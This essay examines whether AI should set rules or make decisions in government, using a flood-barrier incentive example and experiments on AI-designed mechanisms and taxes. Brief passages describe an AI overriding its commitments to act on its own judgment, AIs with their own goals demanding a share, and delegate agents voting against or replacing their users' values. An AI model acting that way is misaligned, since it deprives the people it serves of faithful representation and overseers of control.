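The minister discounts the future at 5% a year, so a unit in year 20 is worth 1/1.05^20 to her today, or about 0.38. There is also a 2.5% chance each year that a government repeals the scheme, so it survives for 20 years with a probability of 0.975^20, or about 0.60. A reward R persuades her only if

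R × 0.975^20 / 1.05^20 > 10

which means that R must exceed about 44. Even if each unit of her reward cost the country a full unit, 44 units in year 20 would be worth only about 24 today at the country's discount rate of 3%. The barrier's net gain is 121, so the country could afford it.

Her impatience alone raises the necessary reward from 10 to about 27, and the risk of repeal accounts for the rest of the increase. A guarantee of payment after repeal would lower the reward to 27 if she fully trusted it. Poor measurement also raises the necessary reward, to about 55 if there is a one-in-five chance that the auditors cannot tell whether she chose well.

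Gersbach (2001), in *Competition of Politicians for Incentive Contracts and Elections*, proposes letting politicians make such promises part of their campaigns. In his model, two candidates offer contracts that tie their later pay to the results of their policies. Competition leads both to offer the same contract, which is just generous enough to make the less patient candidate choose the long-term project. Voters then elect the more patient one. If voters are sure to reject the incumbent at the next election, the contract needs a "golden parachute" that pays the politician even after leaving office. The flood minister would need one, since her term ends 16 years before the reward is due.

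### What a machine would add

Gersbach wanted a special court to enforce the contracts, and John wanted citizens to do the auditing. An AI could take over designing the reward, measuring the results and paying out.

Designing a reward for one flood barrier takes a line of arithmetic. A real minister is also responsible for schools and hospitals, and a large bonus for flood defence could lead her to neglect them. Gersbach left this problem open. Rules that deal with many people and goals at once quickly become too complicated to work out by hand. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues point out in *Deep mechanism design* (2025) that economists have only partly solved the design of an auction with two bidders and two items. An AI can search through far more possible rules than a person can and try them on simulated people, as researchers have done in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design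 Policy Learning* (2025) and *LLM Economist* (2025).

*Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents the closest published design to a rule-setting AI. Zhang and colleagues worry that policymakers put re-election and special interests first. In their framework, people vote on an objective, such as the highest total welfare or the best outcome for the worst-off person. An AI then designs economic rules to serve that objective, people act as they like under the rules, and everybody votes again. The AI can change the rules only by a limited amount each round. It pursues only the current round's objective, and Zhang and colleagues leave longer-term objectives to future research, so somebody would have to add the interests of people who cannot yet vote.

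A machine could help John's auditors most with measurement. If no severe storm comes in 20 years, the barrier will have prevented nothing, although building it may have been wise. John is undecided whether auditors should judge a decision by how it turned out or by what people knew at the time. An AI could store the forecasts from the day of the decision and later estimate the damage with and without the barrier, so that the auditors could consider both. If it removed the one-in-five chance of a useless audit, the necessary reward would fall from 55 to 44. The AI could also report progress early enough for a reward in year 5. That reward would need to be only about 14.5, but it would be based on a forecast of safety rather than on how safe people turned out to be.

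The machine changes the game theory by taking over the job of paying out. A machine that applies a fixed, published test gets no pleasure from generosity and needs no pension, so γ is zero. It needs no reward for being strict and has no successors to trade corrupt favours with. John's chain of auditors would shrink to one. The opportunity for corruption would pass to whoever could rewrite the test or switch the machine off.

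Benevolence alone would not make the machine a reliable payer. By year 20, the barrier is standing, the minister has retired, and the 44 units could buy medicine. A benevolent machine that was free to do whatever was best at that point might well buy the medicine, and a minister who foresaw this would not build the barrier. The machine might still pay to protect its reputation with later ministers, and a long-lived machine has more reason to do so than a government about to leave office. But binding the machine to its own rules would be safer.

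Constantly improving the rules carries a similar danger. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that kept adjusting a tax credit for investment. It measured how firms behaved, chose the best credit assuming they would keep behaving that way, and measured again after they had adapted. In one simulation, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated until it was worse off than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the swings grew larger with every round. An AI that understood how people adapt would avoid the crudest form of this mistake, but people would still have to guess what it would do next. John's assembly has a useful safeguard. Changes to its scoring rules need large majorities in two successive assemblies and take effect only under a third.

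### What people would keep

The best reason to leave the decision with the minister is that she may know something the machine doesn't. Perhaps her engineers have found that the ground is unstable, or the town behind the barrier is about to move. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that a planner cannot simply allocate resources in the best way, because people's preferences are private and they may lie about them. A good rule gives them a reason to act on the truth. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

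The minister's freedom to refuse could also expose the machine's mistakes. This argument is a reconstruction, and it depends on the size of the reward. A reward of 50 is worth about 11.4 to her today, only 1.4 more than her political loss, so a modest doubt about whether the ground is stable would lead her to refuse. A reward of 100 is worth about 22.7, so she would refuse only if she had very serious doubts. If many ministers turn down a moderate reward, the machine has probably made a mistake, but a huge reward can persuade them to accept a bad project. Tying the reward to results helps, because she is then less likely to receive it if the ground is unstable.

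Defenders can add that people still make their own decisions. Gersbach says that his contracts preserve the democratic legitimation of politicians, but in his scheme the politicians write the contracts and the voters choose between them. Zhang and colleagues let citizens vote on the objective and leave the rules to the AI. A minister who responds to a machine's reward has less influence over the rules than Gersbach's candidates, but more say than she would have if the AI made the decisions.

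Finally, rules can be general and public. Kydland and Prescott thought that rules in a democracy should be simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker breaks them, and suggested a two-year delay before new ones take effect. A rule-setting AI could announce that any minister whose project prevents a certain amount of damage will receive 45 units, and voters could debate the figure before it applied. An AI that knew each minister well could save money by offering one minister 45 and a successor who discounts at only 3% just over 30, but voters would find it much harder to check a separate payment for every politician. It would be more defensible to pay both ministers 45, even though the successor would have built the barrier for less.

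## The case for keeping both rules and decisions in human hands

Some writers think AI should neither make a minister's decisions nor control her rewards. Few of them object to AI that only informs people. They disagree about why people should keep this authority. Some value democratic participation for its own sake, while others expect democracy to keep producing better results than a machine would.

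### The Green Leviathan

*Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) asks whether AI can save the planet, and whether people would have to give up their political freedom in return. *Freedom in the Age of Climate Change* (Ritter, 2022), a review of the book, retells its opening story. A man who fought for a green future, perhaps as an eco-terrorist, leaves prison after twenty years and finds that his side has won and that humankind and nature are safe. But smart technology now controls and manipulates everybody's behaviour, so he is still not free.

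Thomas Hobbes thought that life without a strong government would be brutal, and that people should therefore accept an absolute authority, the Leviathan. If climate change threatens human survival, the same reasoning seems to support a green Leviathan with power over the whole planet. In *Freedom in the Anthropocene*, Coeckelbergh (2023) compares a machine with this power to Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, who believes that the Church should relieve people of the burden of free will. He calls the scenario science fiction but thinks it exposes a real dilemma, because climate change gets worse if people do whatever they want, while an authority that forces or steers them may solve the problem but take away their freedom.

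Coeckelbergh responds by questioning what freedom means. Negative freedom is the absence of interference, and by that measure every green tax makes people less free. He prefers the view of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that freedom consists of what people are actually able to do, such as live a long life or take part in politics. This kind of freedom is relational, because it depends on other people, institutions and the natural environment. A family whose house is flooded has lost some of this freedom, even though nobody has ordered them to do anything. A democratic government can therefore restrict what people do and still leave them freer overall.

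Coeckelbergh rejects the Leviathan on the same grounds. Taking part in politics is one of the freedoms people have, so a machine that built the flood barrier but shut citizens out would take away that freedom to protect others. According to Ritter, Coeckelbergh follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that citizens had to solve social problems together, through imagination and experiment. AI could help them by showing who damages the climate most and who suffers most from the damage.

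However, a decision-making AI could also expand what people can do. If the floods were bad enough, the gain in safety might outweigh the lost participation, unless participation has some special weight. Ritter's own doubt is practical. Coeckelbergh's programme needs strong democratic institutions with a global reach, and Ritter wonders whether anybody could establish them.

### Why Sætra became more cautious

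Coeckelbergh later wrote *Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (2023) with Sætra, who in 2020 had provisionally defended giving a machine power over policy. In it, they present the choice as a dilemma between technocracy and democracy, describe two political pathways for AI, and question the assumptions behind them. They also discuss the problems of techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social problems as if technology could fix them, and what role human experts should have alongside AI.

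Sætra's own later comments put much more weight on the democratic process. He writes in *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* that AI should "facilitate deliberation, not replace it". His reason, given in the Pondering AI podcast interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, is that a society does not start with fixed goals that somebody could enter into a machine. People work out what they want, and learn what others want, through slow and frustrating arguments about what to do. Residents who meet to discuss a flood barrier might discover, for example, that they care more about keeping the harbour open than about protecting the car park behind it.

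If he is right, the division between goals and policies in his 2020 scheme is unstable, because people who stopped arguing about policies would also get worse at choosing goals.

Sætra makes a similar objection to some AI meant to help democracy. Google DeepMind's "Habermas machine" collects a group's views and writes a statement that the members can support. In DeepMind's study, it did this better than human mediators. Sætra replies that the members can reach agreement without talking to each other, and may never find out what the others wanted.

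He has not completely reversed his position, and he still thinks AI could help identify effective climate policies. But in a lecture abstract on the University of Oslo website, he argues that if human involvement in politics really matters, it may need new and stronger defences.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman shows why existing arguments for democracy may be too weak. Someone who values democracy only for its results would have to give it up if a machine reliably governed better. The argument from equality was aimed at kings and oligarchs, who rank above other members of society, but a machine is not a member of society with a higher rank. Lechterman thinks the most promising defence is that people ruled by a machine could not see their society as something they had made, even if it served their interests. He is unsure how much this matters, since many people might accept the loss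 in exchange for much less injustice.

### Five reasons to expect democracy to do better

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib defend democracy on the basis of its results. They define liberalism as free markets with a democratic government to correct market failures. They take five standard arguments for democracy and ask whether each would survive advanced AI, the settlement of space and a transformed economy.

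One argument is that voters collectively know a lot. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet considered voters who each have a better than even chance of picking the better of two options. If each is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Goldstein and Salib concede that AI may weaken this argument, because counting votes adds little once technology allows each person to make very accurate predictions. AI could also make voters' errors less independent. If all 101 voters follow the same AI adviser, their majority is no more reliable than the adviser.

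Goldstein and Salib are more confident that democracies will keep providing public goods, which benefit everybody at once. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend on staying in power, and can either hand them out as favours or build something worth 1 unit to every citizen. If she needs ten supporters, favours would give each of them 100 units, so she hands out favours. If she needs 100,000, favours would give each only a hundredth of a unit, so she does better by building. They see no obvious reason why AI would change this calculation, as long as leaders still need many voters.

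Democracy also makes promises credible. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but the poor can foresee that the offer will lapse once the danger passes. This is the same time inconsistency that made the minister doubt her bonus. Giving the poor the vote solves it, because they can then set the taxes themselves and the rich cannot easily take the vote back. AI might remove the threat of revolt by making surveillance perfect, which would give the rich less reason to offer anything. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might also put dangerous weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, or that AIs with their own goals might demand a share. Either development would make a credible way to settle conflicts more valuable.

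The argument from error correction requires less knowledge from voters. They do not need to know the best policy, only to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will become more important because the future could go in more directions than the past could, so governments will make more unexpected mistakes. They add that a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy in place for centuries.

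Finally, voting, debate and individual rights let people with different values compromise. A future population might include enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, with a wider range of goals and more destructive ways to fight over them. Goldstein and Salib also hope that public debate improves people's values, but their case does not depend on this improvement.

Most of these arguments assume that elections still control the government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, comparing states funded by AI profits to oil states, but Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison. A typical oil state owns the oil and needs few citizens to sell it. If private citizens owned the AIs, the government would have to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or shut down production. If a single company owned all the AIs, voters could elect a government to tax it heavily or seize it. Norway's government still responds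 to its voters despite the country's great oil wealth.

But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and a government could hardly seize a company whose machines ran its courts and police. The reply is most convincing when AI is introduced in a healthy democracy and has many competing owners.

Goldstein and Salib also compare the risks, using invented figures. In one example, a small group of well-meaning people could end democracy and try to steer society towards a future worth 50% of the best possible one, with a 20% chance of success. Liberal institutions would be certain to achieve 45%. If failure is worth nothing, seizing power has an expected value of only 10%, so society should keep its liberal institutions. A defender of a well-tested AI would dispute the 20%, but the example still shows why an instrumentalist might refuse a ruler who promises better results but probably won't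 deliver them.

### Does this answer the charge of short-termism?

All five arguments depend on people who can take part in politics or markets now, and as Barrett and Schmidt note in *Longtermist political philosophy*, future people cannot.

A ruler who needs 100,000 supporters will provide public goods, but only the ones those supporters notice and reward. Disaster relief and flood barriers both help large groups, but the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study rewarded relief. Error correction also works poorly for slow problems. Voters see nothing going wrong until the storm comes, and by then the minister who neglected the flood barrier has long been out of office, so they can punish only her successor.

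Goldstein and Salib's most direct answer is longer lives. Someone who expects to live for thousands of years has a selfish reason to care about the distant future. Goldstein and Salib admit that such people might prefer investments whose benefits they can keep for themselves. Those investments would do little for the unborn, although everyone could share in the new technology they paid for. Longer lives would not help much with the flood barrier. Most of the minister's voters will still be alive in year 20, yet she loses votes by building it, and living longer would not extend her time in office.

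Their better answer is that democracies can change their own institutions. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw that industrial capitalism pushed wages down and concentrated power, but did not foresee that democratic governments would respond with the welfare state. Perhaps democracies will find an equally unexpected remedy for short-termism. However, people born in 2080 cannot vote for a sea wall today the way workers could vote for the welfare state once they had the franchise.

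Goldstein and Salib therefore have a stronger case against handing power to a machine than for expecting existing democracies to solve long-term problems. Their case also doesn't clearly rule out an AI that sets rules. They approve of taxes that make polluters pay for the damage they cause, and expect AI to make such damage easier to measure. A parliament that used an AI's figures to set a carbon tax would still be using the liberal toolkit. Letting the AI change the tax without parliament's approval would be a bigger step.

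### How advice can narrow the choice

An AI that only advises can still influence which options people consider. In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, Machen and Pearce (2025) are open to using AI in climate policy but worry that it will shape decisions before the public debate begins.

An AI that searches for the best policy needs an objective and data it can read. If officials ask it for the cheapest way to reduce flood damage, it might compare barriers of different heights and leave out a plan to restore the salt marsh, because nobody has put a number on what the marsh means to residents. Officials and voters would then argue only about the height of the barrier. Similarly, Machen and Pearce note that precision farming software that maximises yields and carbon savings may displace inherited knowledge of the land. The weight a model gives to each aim is a political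 choice, but the public rarely sees it. Old data can also preserve old injustices. Machen and Pearce cite research criticising Louisiana's coastal plan for dealing with flood risk unevenly along lines of race and vulnerability.

They also expect AI to narrow the range of people with influence. Software engineers and statisticians gain influence at the expense of ecologists and atmospheric physicists, and much of the expertise belongs to companies in the United States and China. Citizens may find a climate science chatbot useful, but it gives them no say in policy.

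When AI becomes a routine part of administration, it also becomes harder to know whom to blame, because responsibility is spread among developers and officials, and nobody has to reconsider the arrangement by a set date. By contrast, when a government declares an emergency, people at least know who has taken the extra powers, and the emergency is supposed to end.

These are mostly predictions. Machen and Pearce draw on experience with AI in other fields and on older climate models, whose human designers also chose the weights and left things out. An AI could even lengthen the list of options if somebody asked it to. But the danger is real enough to justify the four principles they propose:

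- Build AI for particular fields, and treat it as one source of knowledge among many.
- Submit its findings to debate among experts and the public, and accept that people can legitimately disagree about them.
- Give experts and ordinary citizens more chances to deliberate while the AI is being used, so that they can challenge the values built into it.
- Take account of knowledge that is hard to quantify.

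For the flood barrier, officials could publish the discount rate and ask residents which options were missing before they ran the model.

### AI as an adviser and a delegate

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two kinds of tool worth building. Some would help people understand the world, by checking facts or forecasting the effects of policies. Others would help groups cooperate, by searching for agreements that negotiators missed or checking that each side kept its commitments. Any of these tools could also help people with bad aims, and work on forecasting might speed up the development of dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the benefits probably outweigh the risks, but for now it would like only a few hundred people to work on them.

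Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, has a more ambitious plan, which he calls "political superintelligence". *Building Political Superintelligence*, published by his research lab, Free Systems, proposes tools that help citizens and their representatives understand trade-offs and contest power, rather than a machine that solves politics for them. Each citizen might have an AI delegate that follows council meetings, reports what her representatives are doing and suggests how to vote. Some delegates might go beyond advice and make policy alongside human supervisors.

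Hall acknowledges that delegates can drift away from their users' values while they work. In one of his experiments, small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal reversed an AI's voting recommendation. He also acknowledges that the companies that build the models control the delegates, so a citizen might not be able to trust hers to complain about its maker.

Hall tested the idea with about thirty Stanford students, as he and his colleagues describe in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals. They then spent a class explaining their views to personal AI agents, which had to predict those votes. The agents were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Two agents got all ten right; one's user had asked for especially difficult questions, and the other's had told the agent to argue with him.

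The agents did worse when they bargained with each other in a simulated legislature. Many paid for votes they already had, and one voted against every preference of the student it represented. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so better models may avoid these mistakes. Hall thinks the harder problem is that people often don't know what they think, which a better model would not solve. An agent then has to interpret its user's values, and may replace them with its own.

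Other projects use AI to help citizens deliberate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes real deliberations in which personal AI agents represented people. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on deliberation and on randomly chosen groups of citizens. It recommends studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The difference matters to the minister because a citizens' assembly that recommends the barrier and then disbands cannot vote her out, but a well-organised residents' association might.

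### What advice leaves unchanged

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that the minister already has good advice and still loses by building the barrier. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people sometimes know about a problem and fail to act, and Hall accepts that intelligence alone cannot settle conflicts of values. Goldstein and Salib admit that an AI allowed only to make proposals and defend them in public might not persuade anybody.

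Advice to voters is more promising than advice to the minister, because voters control part of her reward. Hall cites Snyder and Strömberg's finding that where American newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and legislators worked harder. AI delegates could likewise inform voters about a flood barrier that no newspaper had mentioned.

Whether informing voters would give the minister a reason to build the barrier depends on how informed voters would react. Suppose she would lose 10 units if all voters noticed only the barrier's cost, but gain 5 if they all understood its benefits. If a share *q* of voters understand the benefits, building is worth −10(1 − *q*) + 5*q* to her, which is positive only if *q* is more than two-thirds. If voters who understood the benefits merely stopped punishing her, the 5 would become 0, and she would gain nothing from building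 even if every voter understood them.

Delegates would also work for people alive now. A faithful delegate whose user cared little about the next generation would tell her to vote against the barrier.

Humans can still change the rules while keeping control of them. A parliament could promise the minister 45 units in year 20, and use an advisory AI to work out the figure. Its members face elections too, but this law would do little harm to their chances of re-election, because a later government would have to find the money. For the same reason, they might make the reward far too generous, especially if they hoped to become ministers themselves.

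## What AI-designed rules have achieved in experiments

The figure of 45 units assumes that the minister will respond to a reward as calculated. Researchers have tested AI-designed rules on real people only in online games that lasted minutes and were played for small sums of money, and they have tested AI-designed taxes mostly on simulated people. None of the players in the games was a minister, but the games can still show whether an AI can find a rule that works on people at all, and what tends to go wrong.

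### A rule that won votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked whether an AI could design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for. In their game, four players each receive coins every round and choose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divides it among them. The players complete ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then vote on which to use for a few more paid rounds.

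If the rule divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to her, although the four players together make a net gain of 0.6. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, and contributions under this rule fell from round to round. Inequality makes the problem harder. One player received 10 coins a round, while the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version.

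The AI's rule competed with three schemes designed by people. The strict egalitarian scheme divides the fund equally. The libertarian scheme pays each player 1.6 times what she gave. The liberal egalitarian scheme pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they gave. Suppose the rich player gives 5 of her 10 coins, and three poor players each give both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the schemes divide it like this:

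| Scheme | Rich player gets back | Each poor player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The libertarian scheme gives everybody a reason to contribute but preserves the gap between rich and poor. The liberal egalitarian scheme narrows the gap, but the rich player gets back only half of what she gave and may soon stop giving.

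Training an AI takes far more games than people could play, so Koster and colleagues first built neural networks to serve as virtual players. These imitated how people had played in earlier games and voted according to how much each rule had paid them relative to their endowment. The AI then adjusted its rule by trial and error to win as many of their votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played under both the finished rule and a rival rule.

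Among 2,508 participants, the AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8% against the libertarian scheme and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian scheme. When inequality was greatest, with one player who had 10 coins and three who had 2 each, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian scheme, a result not reliably different from a tie.

Like the liberal egalitarian scheme, the AI's rule paid people mainly for the fraction of their coins that they gave, but players who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. It therefore helped those who started with little and harshly penalized free riders. Philosophers had already described most of this, and the vote between the AI's rule and their version was close, so the AI made a useful improvement to a human idea rather than discovering a new principle of justice.

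Two further experiments tested where the improvement came from. In one, the researchers trained a second AI on virtual players who simply maximised their own earnings, and 57.2% of 736 participants preferred the original AI. The second AI had learned to pay the three poor players and neglect the rich one. The rich player quickly stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less, even though favouring the poor players looks like a good way to win a majority. When all the players had the same endowment, the two rules were about equally popular. The arithmetic for the flood barrier also assumes that the minister simply maximises her payoff, so an AI that relied on it could make a similar mistake.

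In the other experiment, 61 former players spent about an hour learning to divide the fund themselves, and earned £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI's rule to the human referees by 62.4% to 37.6%. The referees had been too lenient with rich players who gave little, and had not rewarded poor players enough for giving a large share of what they had. Koster and colleagues consider this a strong comparison because people have a lifetime of experience with fairness. But people don't become experts on public finance after an hour's practice, and players might have voted differently if they had known which referee was human.

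### Keeping a shared pool alive

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game that was closer to a long-term problem, because when players kept more in one round, they left less for later rounds. A manager, either a formula or an AI, controls a pool of 200 units. Each round, it gives some of the pool to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends if it reaches zero.

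If the manager hands out the whole pool, each player gets 50 units. To refill it, they must together return 1/1.4 of the total, or about 71%, so each would return about 36 and keep about 14. A player who kept all 50 would be better off that round, but the others would have to make up the difference or the pool would shrink.

The first experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, and each of four managers ran 40 of the groups for up to 40 rounds. One manager gave every player the same amount. Another gave money in proportion to what players had returned in the previous round, and a third mixed these two formulas equally. The fourth was an AI trained on virtual players to maximise the total that players took home, rather than their votes. The pool survived to round 40 in the following shares of games:

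| Manager | At least one player still active | All four still active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | about 36% |

Free riders emptied the pool under the equal formula. Under the proportional formula, anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and could never return anything again, which often left only one player drawing from the pool.

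Players under the AI's rules earned about two and a half times as much as those under the proportional formula, the best of the other three. Their earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional formula. The equal and mixed formulas had coefficients of about 0.1, but mostly because everybody earned so little.

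The AI was only slightly better than the proportional formula at keeping the pool from running dry, and only slightly better than the mixed formula at keeping all four players active. Its advantage was that it did both at once. The pool still ran dry in about a third of its games, which would be a worrying failure rate for anything as important as flood defence.

The AI was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It cut off players who returned too little, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer that tempted them to cooperate again.

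Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula that people could understand. A fraction *w* of the handout goes to everyone equally, and the rest goes to players in proportion to what they last returned. The fraction depends on the size of the pool, *R*:

*w* = (*R*/200)^22

When the pool is full, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units, *w* is about 0.32, and at 180 it is about 0.10, so players have to earn nearly all of their money.

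In a second experiment, the formula produced about as much as the AI and shared it more equally. The researchers then retrained the AI on the extra data. The retrained AI produced more than the formula but still shared it less equally. Players clearly preferred the formula, which they found fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation. However, the researchers had explained the formula to players but told them only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the formula partly because it had been explained to them.

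This AI looked at the history of the game and decided how much money each player would get in every round, while the players decided how much to return. It was like a treasury that sets each ministry's budget every year and leaves ministers to spend the money. That puts it somewhere between an AI that sets rules and one that makes decisions. The formula, by contrast, is a full rule, because anyone who knows the size of the pool and the last round's returns can work out the next payment. The formula's success suggests that a government might get most of the benefit by using an AI to discover a good rule, then publishing the rule and switching the AI off.

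### Taxes for simulated people

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) tests AI-designed income taxes, a kind of rule that governments actually set. In its simulated economy, four or ten computer agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The agents have different skills and learn by trial and error to earn money without working too hard. An AI planner sets the income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally. The planner and the agents learn at the same time, so each keeps adapting to the other.

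The main benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how much less people earn when taxes rise. In a very simple economy, where each agent makes only one decision, the AI arrived at almost the same taxes as the formula. In a more complex economy with four agents, the AI did 8% better than the formula on a measure of welfare that favours low earners, and 12% better on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the improvements shrank to 2% and 8.6%.

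The AI did better because Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the richest builder led it to buy less wood and stone. The poorest agents earned too little to pay the higher rate, but they lost income because they sold those materials. High earners also learned to reduce their total tax by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. Finding such a loophole in a simulation is much less harmful than finding it after a law has passed.

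An earlier preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports a trial of an AI-designed tax with people recruited online, who played five-minute games in groups of four for real money. In simulation, the AI's tax had beaten Saez's tax formula by 16% on equality multiplied by productivity. With people, the two did about equally well on that measure, but the AI's tax did better on a measure that gave more weight to the poorest.

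Changes to the game, and not just the switch to real people, may explain why the AI's advantage disappeared. The researchers switched off trading because they could not make it simple enough for participants. Saez's formula goes wrong partly because it ignores trade, so this may have removed the AI's main advantage. Some players also trapped others in corners of the map, which made the results noisier.

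The AI's taxes might have trouble getting through a parliament anyway. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the rates in the original study exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for some people on lower incomes. Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not meant for real-world use.

### Language models as planners and citizens

More recent work replaces these specially trained agents with language models, which can play a teacher or an entrepreneur without learning the game from scratch. In *LLM Economist*, a language model sets taxes for up to 100 simulated workers with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census data. Its best taxes raised the workers' welfare by 93% compared with existing US tax rates. When the researchers searched systematically from the model's solution, they found taxes that raised welfare by 114%. By contrast, *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that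 its language-model planner beat Saez's formula.

Part of each worker's welfare in *LLM Economist* depended on whether the language model predicted that someone with that background would be satisfied with the taxes, so the 93% figure partly reflects a language model's predictions of what entrepreneurs and teachers want. The simulated workers could also vote for a new planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off, so simulated elections, like real ones, can let a majority exploit a minority.

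Such simulations are useful to a rule-setting AI only if the simulated citizens behave like real ones. They can come close on surveys. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites a study that built agents from interviews with 1,052 people. The agents matched the people's survey answers 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Simulated citizens match real people less well when they have to respond to each other. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve language models play several well-known economic games. In a game much like Koster and colleagues' common fund, eight of the eleven models tested gave about as much as people do in the first round, but none matched what people give by the end. Swapping the order of two options reduced one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage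 points. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may do better. But a reward given in year 20 depends on how people behave after many rounds, which all of these models failed to reproduce.

*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that changing the treatment in an experiment simulated with a language model can also change the kind of person the model simulates. If a researcher asks for a minister with a bonus of 45 units, the model may simulate a more ambitious politician than it would without the bonus. The researcher might then mistake the difference between the two ministers for an effect of the bonus. Describing the minister in more detail reduces the problem. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that better techniques are not enough, and that nobody should simulate a population for policy purposes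 unless that population participates and someone is accountable for the results.

### From one game to a country

Applying results from a game to a government would be easier if a rule that worked in one game also worked in similar games. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, using a simple rule that lets players pay to punish each other. They recruited 7,100 people and created 360 versions of a common-fund game, varying features such as the number of players, the number of rounds and whether players could talk.

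Punishment increased average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But punishment is expensive, and groups often ended up worse off. Depending on the version of the game, the same rule raised a group's efficiency (its earnings on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation) by as much as 43% or cut it by as much as 44%. The best predictor of whether efficiency rose or fell was whether players could communicate.

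Koster and colleagues tested their rules on players who could not talk to each other, which is a reason for caution about applying the rules elsewhere. Ministers talk to other ministers, donors, journalists and lawyers. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study in which simulated bidders in repeated auctions learned to collude, more often under some auction rules than others. Ministers who met every week would find collusion easier than those bidders did.

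In the same experiments, Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on some versions of the game, and these models predicted the effect of punishment in new versions better than experts did. A rule-setting AI might likewise learn which rewards work in which circumstances. But it would need results from many comparable cases, and its designers could not recruit flood ministers from 360 countries.

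People also know less about the flood barrier than players knew about the games. The common fund always grew by a factor of 1.6, and nobody could dispute what a coin was worth. For the barrier, the damage figure of 400 is a forecast and the 3% discount rate is a moral choice. Players in the pool game saw the result of their decisions within a minute or two, but the minister may never find out whether her decision was right.

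Most importantly, the players who looked after the pool were the ones who later benefited from it. The game therefore tests patience and trust, but not willingness to make sacrifices for people who are not yet born. A closer test would have each group inherit its pool from the previous group and leave whatever remained to the next, with no reward for leaving more. If an AI-designed rule kept the pool full in that game, that result would be much better evidence that such rules can protect future generations.

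### When people learn the rule

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that forecasts based on past behaviour can fail when policy changes, because people act partly on what they expect the government to do. This is now known as the Lucas critique. An AI might find, for example, that flood barriers have usually been worth building where forecasts of damage were high, and start to reward ministers according to those forecasts. Ministers would then have a reason to commission gloomier forecasts, and the forecasts would become a worse guide to which barriers are worth building.

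Zheng and colleagues say the AI Economist does not have this problem, because its agents adapt to every new tax. That is true inside the simulation, where the agents even discovered a way to avoid tax. But they could only use the options the programmers had given them, so they could not hide income, hire an accountant or campaign against the planner.

Koster and colleagues' pool game gives more encouraging evidence, because it involved people. Their simulations with virtual players correctly predicted how well the simple formula would work, although the researchers had no data from anyone playing under it. In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI, but fell under the proportional formula. If people had been learning to exploit the AI, earnings under it should have fallen too. However, they had less than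 an afternoon to find a weakness, and the researchers had told them only the AI's general aim.

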